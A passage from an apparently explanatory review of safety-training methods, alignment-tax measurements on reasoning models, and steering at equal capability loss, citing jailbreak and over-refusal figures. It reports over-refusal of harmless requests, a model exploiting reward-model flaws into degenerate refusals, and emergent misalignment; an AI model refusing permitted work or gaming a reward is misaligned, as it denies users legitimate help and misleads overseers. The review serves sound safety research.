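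The ranking also depends on the base model. DPO beats KTO on all three datasets with LLaMA-7B, but KTO beats DPO on all three with Qwen2, by about 26 points on the two unfamiliar ones. ORPO is the weakest of the three methods with both models. Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two model families, which is true of ORPO but not of the order of DPO and KTO. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, not from retraining with new seeds, so chance in training may account for part of the reversal.

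Greater safety did not reduce variety much. On familiar instructions, a combined measure of how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ ranged only from 0.46 to 0.49 across SFT and the four algorithms. Length changed more, with the judge rating 62% of PPO's answers at least as concise as the reference answer, compared with 43% of DPO's.

The models trained with the four algorithms also refused no more than about 5% of harmless requests. However, those were everyday instructions that few models would refuse, not requests that merely sound dangerous.

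### What "the same data" can mean

All of these studies try to give each algorithm the same data, but the algorithms cannot use it in the same way. Suppose a dataset contains one prompt with a good answer, A, and a bad answer, B. SFT trains the model to reproduce A and does not use B. DPO and ORPO use the fact that A is better than B. KTO treats A as good and B as bad, without comparing them. PPO uses the pair only to train the reward model, so the language model does not learn directly from either answer.

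Researchers therefore have to choose what to hold equal, and each choice leaves something else mixed up with the algorithm.

| Held equal | What can still explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | How much of each pair the algorithm uses and, for PPO, the quality of the reward model |
| Prompts | Who wrote the answers, and whether they include unsafe ones |
| Training tokens | How much of the budget goes on rejected answers |
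| Only the budget, with data suited to each algorithm | Anything about the data |

Li and colleagues used the same preference pairs for PPO and DPO, which makes their comparison about as close as possible, but PPO still depended on a reward model that misjudged about three pairs in ten. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out that PPO also uses a separate set of prompts, which the model answers during training, and that DPO has no equivalent.

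A weak reward model can make a good training algorithm perform poorly. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that GRPO did poorly when used for safety training on Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The suggested cause is that the model exploited flaws in a learned reward and drifted into degenerate refusals. Testing whether GRPO itself is at fault would require trying it with a better reward model. Best-of-16 sampling is a partial check on reward model quality because it uses the reward model without PPO. In the experiment by Janiak and colleagues, it reduced harmful answers on BeaverTails from 58.1% to 45.3%, so their reward model carried some information about safety.

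The SFT arm had no safety data, so the large gap between SFT and DPO reflects both the added safety examples and DPO itself. An SFT arm trained on the safe answers from the same pairs would separate the two effects.

Training data can also differ between methods even when the prompts and number of tokens match. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained instruction-tuned models on harmless tasks, such as mathematics and legal reasoning, to see how much of their existing safety survived. It describes the data as identical across six methods, but the rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, which SFT did not use. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on mathematics problems, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO and 8.5% after SFT, averaged over training budgets. The unsafe answers can't fully explain this difference, because DPO used them too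 and its rate was 9.1%. On the other three training datasets, the six methods differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, less than the margins of error.

### Three methods on three base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared SFT, ORPO and reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), which trains the model on examples that reason about whether a request is harmful before answering it. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They call all three "base models", but also describe Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model whose thinking mode can be switched on or off, which suggests that its developer had already post-trained it.

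The training data varied along with the objective, so the paper's claim that only the objective varies is too strong. SFT and Ra-SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, so safety made up a fifth of their data. ORPO used 11,179 pairs, apparently all from the safety dataset. Ra-SFT also had an advantage because a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the reasoning it was trained on.

In the table below, lower is better throughout. WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT contain jailbreak attempts, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

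| Model and method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed (%) | StrongREJECT attacks that succeed (%) | XSTest requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, Ra-SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, before training | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
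| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, before training | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, Ra-SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

On every model, ORPO resists WildJailbreak best and SFT refuses the most harmless requests. ORPO refuses fewer harmless requests than Ra-SFT on Llama and more on Gemma and Qwen, although only the Gemma gap is clearly larger than the margin of error. ORPO beat plain SFT both here and in the study by Janiak and colleagues. Its poor results in that study came from comparisons with other preference algorithms, so they don't contradict its good results here.

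The results for capability were less clear. On 200 general-knowledge questions, SFT scored highest on Llama and Gemma, and Ra-SFT scored highest on Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues give no scores for the models before training, so the alignment tax, meaning any capability lost through alignment training, is unknown. Small gaps between scores also mean little, because the Qwen ORPO model scored 49.5% in one unsteered run and 57.0% in another.

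They then looked at how each model computes a refusal. Using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they subtracted the average activations on one kind of prompt from the average on the other to get a "refusal direction". On all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after Ra-SFT.

To find the parts responsible, they ran a model on a harmful prompt and replaced the activations of one part with those from a harmless prompt. They measured the result as

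effect = (L(patched) − L(harmful)) / (L(harmless) − L(harmful))

where L compares the model's scores for the likeliest refusing and complying tokens. An effect of 1 means that the swap made the model react as it would to the harmless prompt, so that part was sustaining the refusal. An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and a negative effect means that the part had been holding refusal back.

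The internal mechanism depends on the base model as well as the training method. In Llama, the component with the strongest effect after SFT was a single attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), at −0.33. After Ra-SFT, it was a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, at +0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly after both SFT and ORPO. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the strongest effects under all three methods.

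Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not just the data, changes how refusal works. Ra-SFT, their most distinctive arm, is weak evidence for this because it has the same objective as SFT. Both train the model to imitate example answers, and the examples differ only in whether they include reasoning. The change in data alone could equally explain why the mechanism changed.

### When safety measures disagree

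Whether training makes a model safer can depend on the safety benchmark used. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama-8B model trained on school mathematics problems that was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that a method can protect one kind of safety but not another. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it. In their experiments, it limited the rise in successful jailbreaks but did nothing to stop the model from agreeing more often with narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements. ORPO prevented that increase in agreement.

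The results also depend on the grader. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals on XSTest by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and found that Gemma refused 36.0% of the harmless requests after SFT. With LlamaGuard-3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, the figure was 0.0%. A needless refusal is still a safe answer, so a safety classifier would not flag it.

Averaging the scores doesn't settle such disagreements, because someone has to choose the weights. For Ra-SFT and ORPO on Gemma, the next table combines the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks resisted (61.4 for Ra-SFT, 96.6 for ORPO) with the percentage of XSTest requests accepted (99.2 for Ra-SFT, 68.4 for ORPO).

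| Weight on resisting jailbreaks | Ra-SFT | ORPO | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89.8 | 75.5 | Ra-SFT |
| 50% | 80.3 | 82.5 | ORPO |
| 75% | 70.9 | 89.6 | ORPO |

ORPO beats Ra-SFT when jailbreaks get more than about 47% of the weight, so it wins at equal weights, but only when WildJailbreak is the jailbreak test. With StrongREJECT instead, equal weights give Ra-SFT 95.7 and ORPO 84.2, and ORPO needs a weight of about 80% on jailbreaks to win. On Llama, ORPO wins at any weighting because it scores better on all three tests.

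## Safety training on reasoning models: measuring what it costs in capability

Safety training can weaken a reasoning model's main strength, reasoning at length before it answers. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured safety and reasoning ability at each stage of a simplified version of the process DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1 model.

Developers first train an instruction-tuned model to reason, then train it on safety data. Huang and colleagues skipped the first stage by downloading s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made from Qwen-32B-Instruct. They then ran SFT on separate copies, each with five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. Both datasets pair harmful questions with refusals, but the reasoning before the refusal differs. DirectRefusal always uses the sentence "I should not answer this question!", while SafeChain uses a long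 chain of thought about the particular request, taken from a DeepSeek reasoning model.

The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, according to an automated classifier.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
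|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, which left the model less accurate than Qwen had been before it was trained to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. For each point by which harmful answers fell, accuracy fell by about 0.52 points with DirectRefusal and 0.24 with SafeChain.

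The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there is three questions. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the DirectRefusal training of s1.1-32B, apparently with the same settings. The GPQA score was the same, but the MATH500 score was 74.4%, a loss of 18 points, compared with 48.8% in the earlier study, a loss of 43 points.

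Huang and colleagues also tried two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO-32B, it lowered the score by eight points, and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The LIMO model lost capability without becoming safer, which doesn't fit the seemingly unavoidable trade-off that Huang and colleagues describe.

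### Why the safer dataset cost more

Every DirectRefusal example trains the model both to refuse and to stop reasoning after one sentence. Stopping early is harmless when the request is dangerous, but it severely hurts performance on mathematics problems. SafeChain preserves long reasoning, which protects accuracy but also lets the model reason its way into answering dangerous requests. When Huang and colleagues asked for a Spanish obscenity, the DirectRefusal model refused at once, while the SafeChain model reasoned at length about which word was meant and listed several others.

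This explanation is plausible, but Huang and colleagues did not test it. They did not report the length of the models' answers to mathematics problems or how many of those problems the models refused. They also used only SFT, whereas DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for its safety stage.

Xie and colleagues found that DirectRefusal reduced the MATH500 score of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, from 81.4% to 10.2%. The trained model also refused about half of the harmless requests in XSTest, whereas the original model had accepted them all. It relied heavily on stock refusal phrases from its training data, and Xie and colleagues think this is why its answers to mathematics problems share so few words with the original model's. If they are right, part of the drop in the mathematics score comes from refusals rather than mistakes.

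### Earlier remedies

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI saw a similar loss of capability when they used SFT and PPO to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they report that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, commonsense and translation. They greatly reduced the losses by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict text from its pretraining data, and human reviewers liked its answers as much as they had without those updates.

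Outsiders seldom have a model's pretraining data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its data are public. They gave it instruction training, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on whichever of its own answers a reward model scored highest. The best remedy they found for the resulting losses was model averaging, which blends the weights from before and after this alignment training:

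θ(averaged) = (1 − α) θ(before) + α θ(after)

Varying α from 0 to 1 gives a trade-off curve for averaging. This curve was better than those of nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. Averaging also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replay used four times as much data as the alignment training. All of the remedies reduced reward somewhat.

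### Whether newer methods remove the tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments start from instruction-tuned models without reasoning training, intervene in the updates themselves. Their method computes gradients on small samples of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It then subtracts from the safety gradient g the part that lies in the subspace spanned by those gradients:

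g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. A small step along g′ leaves performance on the general samples unchanged, to a first approximation. The relevant directions shift during training, so the method recomputes them every few steps.

The average gain reported for Qwen is a poor measure of how much capability safety training removes, because it averages the percentage changes in ten safety and capability scores, which gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the starting model scored 3.33%, the ordinary safety-trained model 0.53% and the projected one 3.03%. That gap of 2.5 percentage points between the two trained models accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which projection raised the average gain. Plain averages of the four safety scores and of the six general scores are easier to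 interpret.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Safety | General capability | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 | |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| With LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 14.1 |
| With 10,000 general examples | 73.7 | 54.1 | 2.9 |
| With model averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 2.4 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |

Projection removed more than half of the capability loss from safety training, with almost no reduction in safety. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the capability loss from 6.3 points to 1.4. Model averaging cut it slightly further, to 1.1, but its safety score was seven points lower.

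Xie and colleagues change the data instead. They suspect that safety examples do damage because other models or people wrote them in a style unlike the target model's. In distribution-grounded refinement, the target model restates each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If the new version exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, a filter replaces it with the original text. The baseline is ordinary SFT on the original examples. Besides DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues use STAR-1, whose examples reason about a safety policy, and R1-ACT, whose examples assess in three steps whether a request is harmful.

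| Model and dataset | Reasoning before | Reasoning, SFT | Reasoning, refined | Safety, SFT | Safety, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

The loss in reasoning performance shrank in every case, but between 8 and 16 points remained. It disappeared in one further test, where Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on refined DirectRefusal data with a memory-saving form of LoRA. That model scored 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety. The matching LoRA run on the original examples left all three averaged safety scores unchanged, so the training seems to have had no effect and the run is not a useful baseline.

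Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combined gradient projection with reinforcement learning. They started from reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning smaller models trained on its outputs. After a short round of SFT, they used GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests, mathematics, code and general questions. GPT-4o graded the responses to harmful requests on four points:

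- whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety
- whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content
- whether they agreed with each other
- whether the answer gave useful advice

The method changes the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the one from the reasoning tasks. The table shows average capability on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Arm | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
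|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 |
| PPO, single safety reward | 44.09 | 62.10 | 72.21 |
| GRPO, single safety reward | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 |
| SAVeR² | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 |

SAVeR² also had the highest average safety score at every size. Its average capability loss is close to zero, but there was less loss to prevent here than in the other experiments, since GRPO with a simple safety reward lost at most 3.8 points. Some individual scores still fell. The 7B model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and the full 671-billion-parameter R1 dropped from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, the only general test reported for it.

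The SAVeR² arm also practised mathematics and coding, which may have offset a loss from the safety training. A tax near zero therefore does not show that the safety training left capability intact. A better reference would be the same model given the same practice without the safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues use such a reasoning-only update in their mathematical derivation, but not as an arm in their main results. On the 7B model, leaving out the practice lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 33.7% to 30.1%, while keeping the practice but removing the projection lowered it to 32.5%.

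### Competing explanations of the tax

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for the loss in capability, which may all be partly right. One is forgetting, in which training on safety data overwrites older skills because the data differ from what the model learned before. Xie and colleagues found that training on more of the original DirectRefusal examples, up to 600, reduced reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of refined examples from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

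Accuracy was also lower in trained models whose answers to mathematics problems were less like the original model's. This correlation is weak evidence about the cause, since a model that has become worse at mathematics will write different answers. The experiment with refined examples is better evidence, but a model that restates a six-word thought in its own words probably makes it longer, so refinement may work by restoring longer reasoning.

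Shortened reasoning is therefore a rival explanation. It fits the results for STAR-1, whose examples already contain deliberation. Ordinary SFT did the least damage there, and refinement helped least. However, Xie and colleagues cite a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. An experiment that refined the examples without changing their length could distinguish between the two explanations. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) presents *PreSafe*, a method that trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. The paper reports strong results on both jailbreaks and AIME24.

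The remaining explanation is that safety and capability share internal machinery, so that changing one changes the other. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives this idea a geometric form. Safety is a unit vector v in the model's activations at one layer. Each capability i has a unit vector cᵢ, which points in the direction that raises its score fastest. The tax rate for that capability is

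τᵢ = (v · cᵢ)²

which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. For several capabilities together,

τ = ‖Pv‖²

where P projects v onto the subspace that the capability directions span. A rate of 0 means that safety is perpendicular to every capability, and a rate of 1 means that it lies entirely within their subspace. If training can move the activations by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves all the capabilities unchanged is B√(1 − τ). With τ = 0.36, for example, the model can have 80% of the maximum safety gain at no cost.

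The rate τ measures the size of the overlap but not its sign. It is 0.36 whether v · c is −0.6 or +0.6, but moving towards safety reduces the capability in the first case and improves it in the second. Young says any safety gain requires a capability loss when τ is 1, but that is true only if the two directions are opposed.

The formula also assumes that a model encodes safety and each capability as directions in its activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Young adds that the formula holds only for small changes, since larger ones may rotate the directions, and only for average behaviour, so it does not cover adversarial attacks. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* casts doubt on the hypothesis. It reports that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify unsafe behaviour, and it finds no subspace that governs safety alone.

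Young reports no new experiments but cites earlier results that fit the theory. For example, *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu et al., 2026) applies a form of gradient projection to reinforcement learning. Its abstract reports no loss of accuracy on general tasks, including mathematics and coding. Young, however, describes losses below 1% on most of the paper's benchmarks, with mathematics and coding as exceptions, and suggests that those skills overlap more with safety. The formula gives the best trade-off between safety and capability available from a particular starting model, but it cannot explain why DirectRefusal and SafeChain reduced the same model's capability by such different amounts.

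### How a capability score can mislead

A benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 mathematics problems and solves 48 of the other 60, it scores 48%, although it solved 80% of the problems it tried. By counting refusals within the capability test, researchers can see how much they lower the score and compare models on the problems that both attempted.

A capability suite can also miss needless refusals. In the SAVeR² experiments, safety training raised the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.7% to 47.7% across three over-refusal tests. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but the safety scores in the main results match those of the version trained without them. The model with almost no measured capability loss therefore appears to be the one that refused nearly half of these harmless requests.

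The control is a separate over-refusal test. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B only on harmful prompts, and reported false refusals on two over-refusal tests alongside the models' reasoning scores.

Answer length can distort scores in either direction. Xie and colleagues limited reasoning and answer to 5,000 tokens combined, which could penalise a model for thinking too long. This may be why s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%. Safety training that shortened the reasoning could raise such a score without making the model more capable. To detect this, researchers can report how many answers hit the limit and repeat the test with a higher limit. If training has made the answers too short, researchers can prompt the model to keep reasoning and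 see whether accuracy recovers.

Benchmarks close to the training data can miss losses in other skills. SAVeR² trained on mathematics and code, and four of its five capability tests cover the same subjects. In gradient projection, the choice of reference data also affects which skills the model keeps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's SimpleQA score fell from 3.33% to 1.94% after DPO with only helpfulness data as the reference, but to 3.17% with only truthfulness data. Evaluations can control for this by testing skills that neither the training data nor the reference data cover. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, commonsense question answering improved early in training, while translation and reading comprehension were already getting worse.

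## Steering and fine-tuning methods compared at equal capability loss

When a method's strength can be adjusted, as with the blending weight in model averaging, a single pair of safety and capability scores depends on the chosen setting as much as on the method. If one team tests its method at a weak setting and another tests a rival at a strong one, the rival may score higher on safety and lower on capability even if the two methods are equally good.

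To compare methods at equal capability loss, researchers can run each method at a range of strengths and plot a trade-off curve of the safety it reaches at each level of loss. They can also set a capability budget, the largest loss they will accept, and compare the best safety gain each method achieves within it. One method dominates another if it gains at least as much safety at every budget and more at some.

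The following example is invented. It shows the safety points that two methods gain within two budgets.

| Capability budget | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | 10 |
| 5 points | 30 | 45 |

A is better if the model can lose only 1 point of capability, and B is better if it can lose 5. Neither dominates, so the choice depends on the capability-loss budget. Straight lines through the measurements would cross at 2.6 points, but two measurements per method can't show where between 1 and 5 the real curves cross, so which method is better at 3 points is unknown. If B had gained 25 points at the 1-point budget, it would have dominated A at both budgets tested.

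A study that reported only A at a 1-point capability loss and B at a 5-point loss would show gains of 20 and 45 points, and B would look more than twice as effective. Researchers can also compare capability at the same behavioural effect, as *Steering Under Compression* (2026) does. A developer who needs a gain of 40 points can get it from B with a capability loss of no more than 5 points, but not from A.

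Researchers should choose the capability-loss budget before they see the results. Otherwise, if method A does better at a 1-point loss and method B does better at a 5-point loss, each inventor can truthfully claim that their method is better by reporting only the budget that favors it.

Curves do cross in real experiments. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered three instruction-tuned models towards personality traits. They counted only the steering strengths at which fluency and relevance both passed a threshold of 85 out of 100. Their own method raised trait scores by 29% on average, and an older method, Linear-AcT, raised them by 24%. At a threshold of 90, their method's average gain was 17% and Linear-AcT's was 25%. However, Linear-AcT had no acceptable setting for one trait on one model at the stricter threshold, so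 its average left that trait out. Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 85 is arbitrary, and they report results for thresholds from 50 to 90.

### Contrastive activation addition within a budget

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied capability budgets to contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common steering method. CAA builds its steering vector from pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a behaviour and the other showing its opposite. The model reads each version, and the researcher records its activations at the answer, h⁺ and h⁻, in one layer. The vector is the average difference over N pairs:

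v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Features that both versions share, such as the topic of the question, largely cancel out. Raj rescaled the vectors so that those for different behaviours had the same length within a layer. While the model writes its answer, CAA adds a multiple of the vector to the activations x at each token:

x′ = x + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and a larger value pushes harder.

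The four models, all already instruction-tuned, were Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Four models and seven behaviours, with two directions for each behaviour, make 56 cases.

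For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect. He then tried values of α from −2 to 2 and kept the one with the largest effect among those that stayed within a limit on accuracy loss. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). If no useful value met the limit, he left α at zero. Because he chose the layer without considering capability, another layer might have given a better trade-off.

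Raj then tested each setting, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if it still clearly changed the behaviour and stayed within the allowed capability loss on all three tests.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Survived | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

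At the strictest budget, most failures were on the capability tests. Steering still changed the behaviour as intended in 23 of the 24 cases, but only 9 met the budget. Across the 109 distinct settings chosen at any budget, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the selection questions and 12.4 on the new ones.

A large enough disturbance of any kind might change a model's answers, so Raj compared each setting with three sorts of control:

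- random vectors of the same length
- vectors built from the same pairs after randomly swapping which answer counted as positive
- random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as CAA did

In the last control, Raj compared directions at equal disruption, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). All three kinds of control vector had average effects close to zero, so the learned direction matters. The evidence is less consistent for individual settings. CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of the swapped-label controls at 72.5% of settings overall, but at only 53.1% on Llama 3.1. That percentile is a rough estimate because each setting had only 20 control vectors.

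### Sampling error at a 1-point budget

The low survival rate at 1 point does not mean that steering usually costs more than 1 point. Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, rather than the measured change itself, to stay within the budget. If steering changes the result on a share d of n questions, with gains and losses about equal, the standard error of the accuracy change is roughly

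√(d/n)

Suppose steering does no real harm but changes the result on 4% of questions, half in each direction. With 1,500 questions, as in Raj's final MMLU and HellaSwag tests, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the interval extends about 1 point either side of the measured change. Harmless steering would therefore fail a 1-point budget about half the time on each test. If the results were independent, it would pass all three required tests only about one time in ten. With a 3-point budget, it would almost always pass. Narrowing the interval to a quarter of a point either side would take about 24,000 questions per test.

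The selection procedure adds to the problem. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so the chosen setting tends to be close to the limit. Some settings get under it by luck and are likely to do worse on new questions. Raj lists sampling uncertainty among the study's limitations and accepts that the low survival rate may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds.

### Losses outside the protected tests

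Limiting losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag to 3 points each did not protect other abilities. Raj tested the settings chosen under this limit on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On WikiText-2, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.63% on average, and by more where steering was stronger. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points.

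The mathematics result is less certain for any particular case. Each test used only 64 problems, so each problem changes the score by about 1.6 points, and the decrease was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The average is more certain, although every case used the same 64 problems.

All three protected tests are multiple-choice. Mathematics scores may have fallen more because a single early mistake can ruin a long calculation but not a multiple-choice answer. A budget that included some tests of written reasoning would probably have ruled out some of these settings.

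Raj had measured the behavioural gains on questions with two possible answers, and they also carried over only partly to free writing, where an AI judge scored each behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy moved as intended, falling from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and rising to 2.77 with positive steering. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. Steering in either direction raised hallucination, from 1.86 to about 2.08. A trade-off curve drawn from the two-answer questions would therefore overstate what a developer could gain by steering a chatbot towards refusal or away from hallucination.

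### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Raj studied only one method, while *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 on two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods included many kinds of activation steering, as well as prompting, SFT and LoRA. The paper tested how well each method made answers express a given concept, so it measured control over content rather than safety. It then averaged eleven side effects of each method, on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and other measures.

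No activation steering method dominated a prompt written by another language model. Some methods expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but always with greater side effects.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights to check whether the result depended on weighting all eleven side effects equally. When they sampled evenly from all possible weightings, more than 99.8% of draws on each model had no method that dominated prompting. When they put most of the weight on a few side effects, that share fell to 88.6% on the smaller model and 92.1% on the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities has more reason to check the individual scores.

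This is weaker evidence about fine-tuning. Most steering methods had 14 strength settings, but SFT and LoRA had one each, so they appear as single points rather than curves. Training them for fewer passes might have given milder versions with a better trade-off. SFT also covered only 20 concepts, compared with 500 for the other methods.

The advantage of prompting may not hold for other targets. Xenos and colleagues found that a short instruction beat every steering method at expressing concepts, but their own method beat the instruction for personality traits on all three models.

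### Keeping a model aligned while it learns a new task

Researchers can also use trade-off curves to compare ways of protecting alignment during later training. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of preventing this with a small set of examples of good behaviour, called alignment data.

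| Method | How it tries to protect alignment |
|---|---|
| Mixed data | Adds the alignment data to the task data, sometimes with extra weight |
| KL penalty | Penalises the model when its predictions on the alignment data move away from the original model's |
| Representation constraint | Does the same for the model's internal activations |
| Gradient projection | Removes from each task update the part that overlaps with the gradient on the alignment data |
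| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers alongside the task |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the LoRA update onto a direction obtained by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned version |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the alignment data in separate, perpendicular sets of LoRA weights |

In one experiment, the goal was to teach Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while keeping it aligned on everything else. This task stands in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere. The alignment data consisted of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The KL penalty and DPO had the best trade-off curves between learning the task and staying aligned. Mixing in the alignment data without extra weight slightly reduced general alignment. Giving it more weight improved alignment, but the model learned the task less well.

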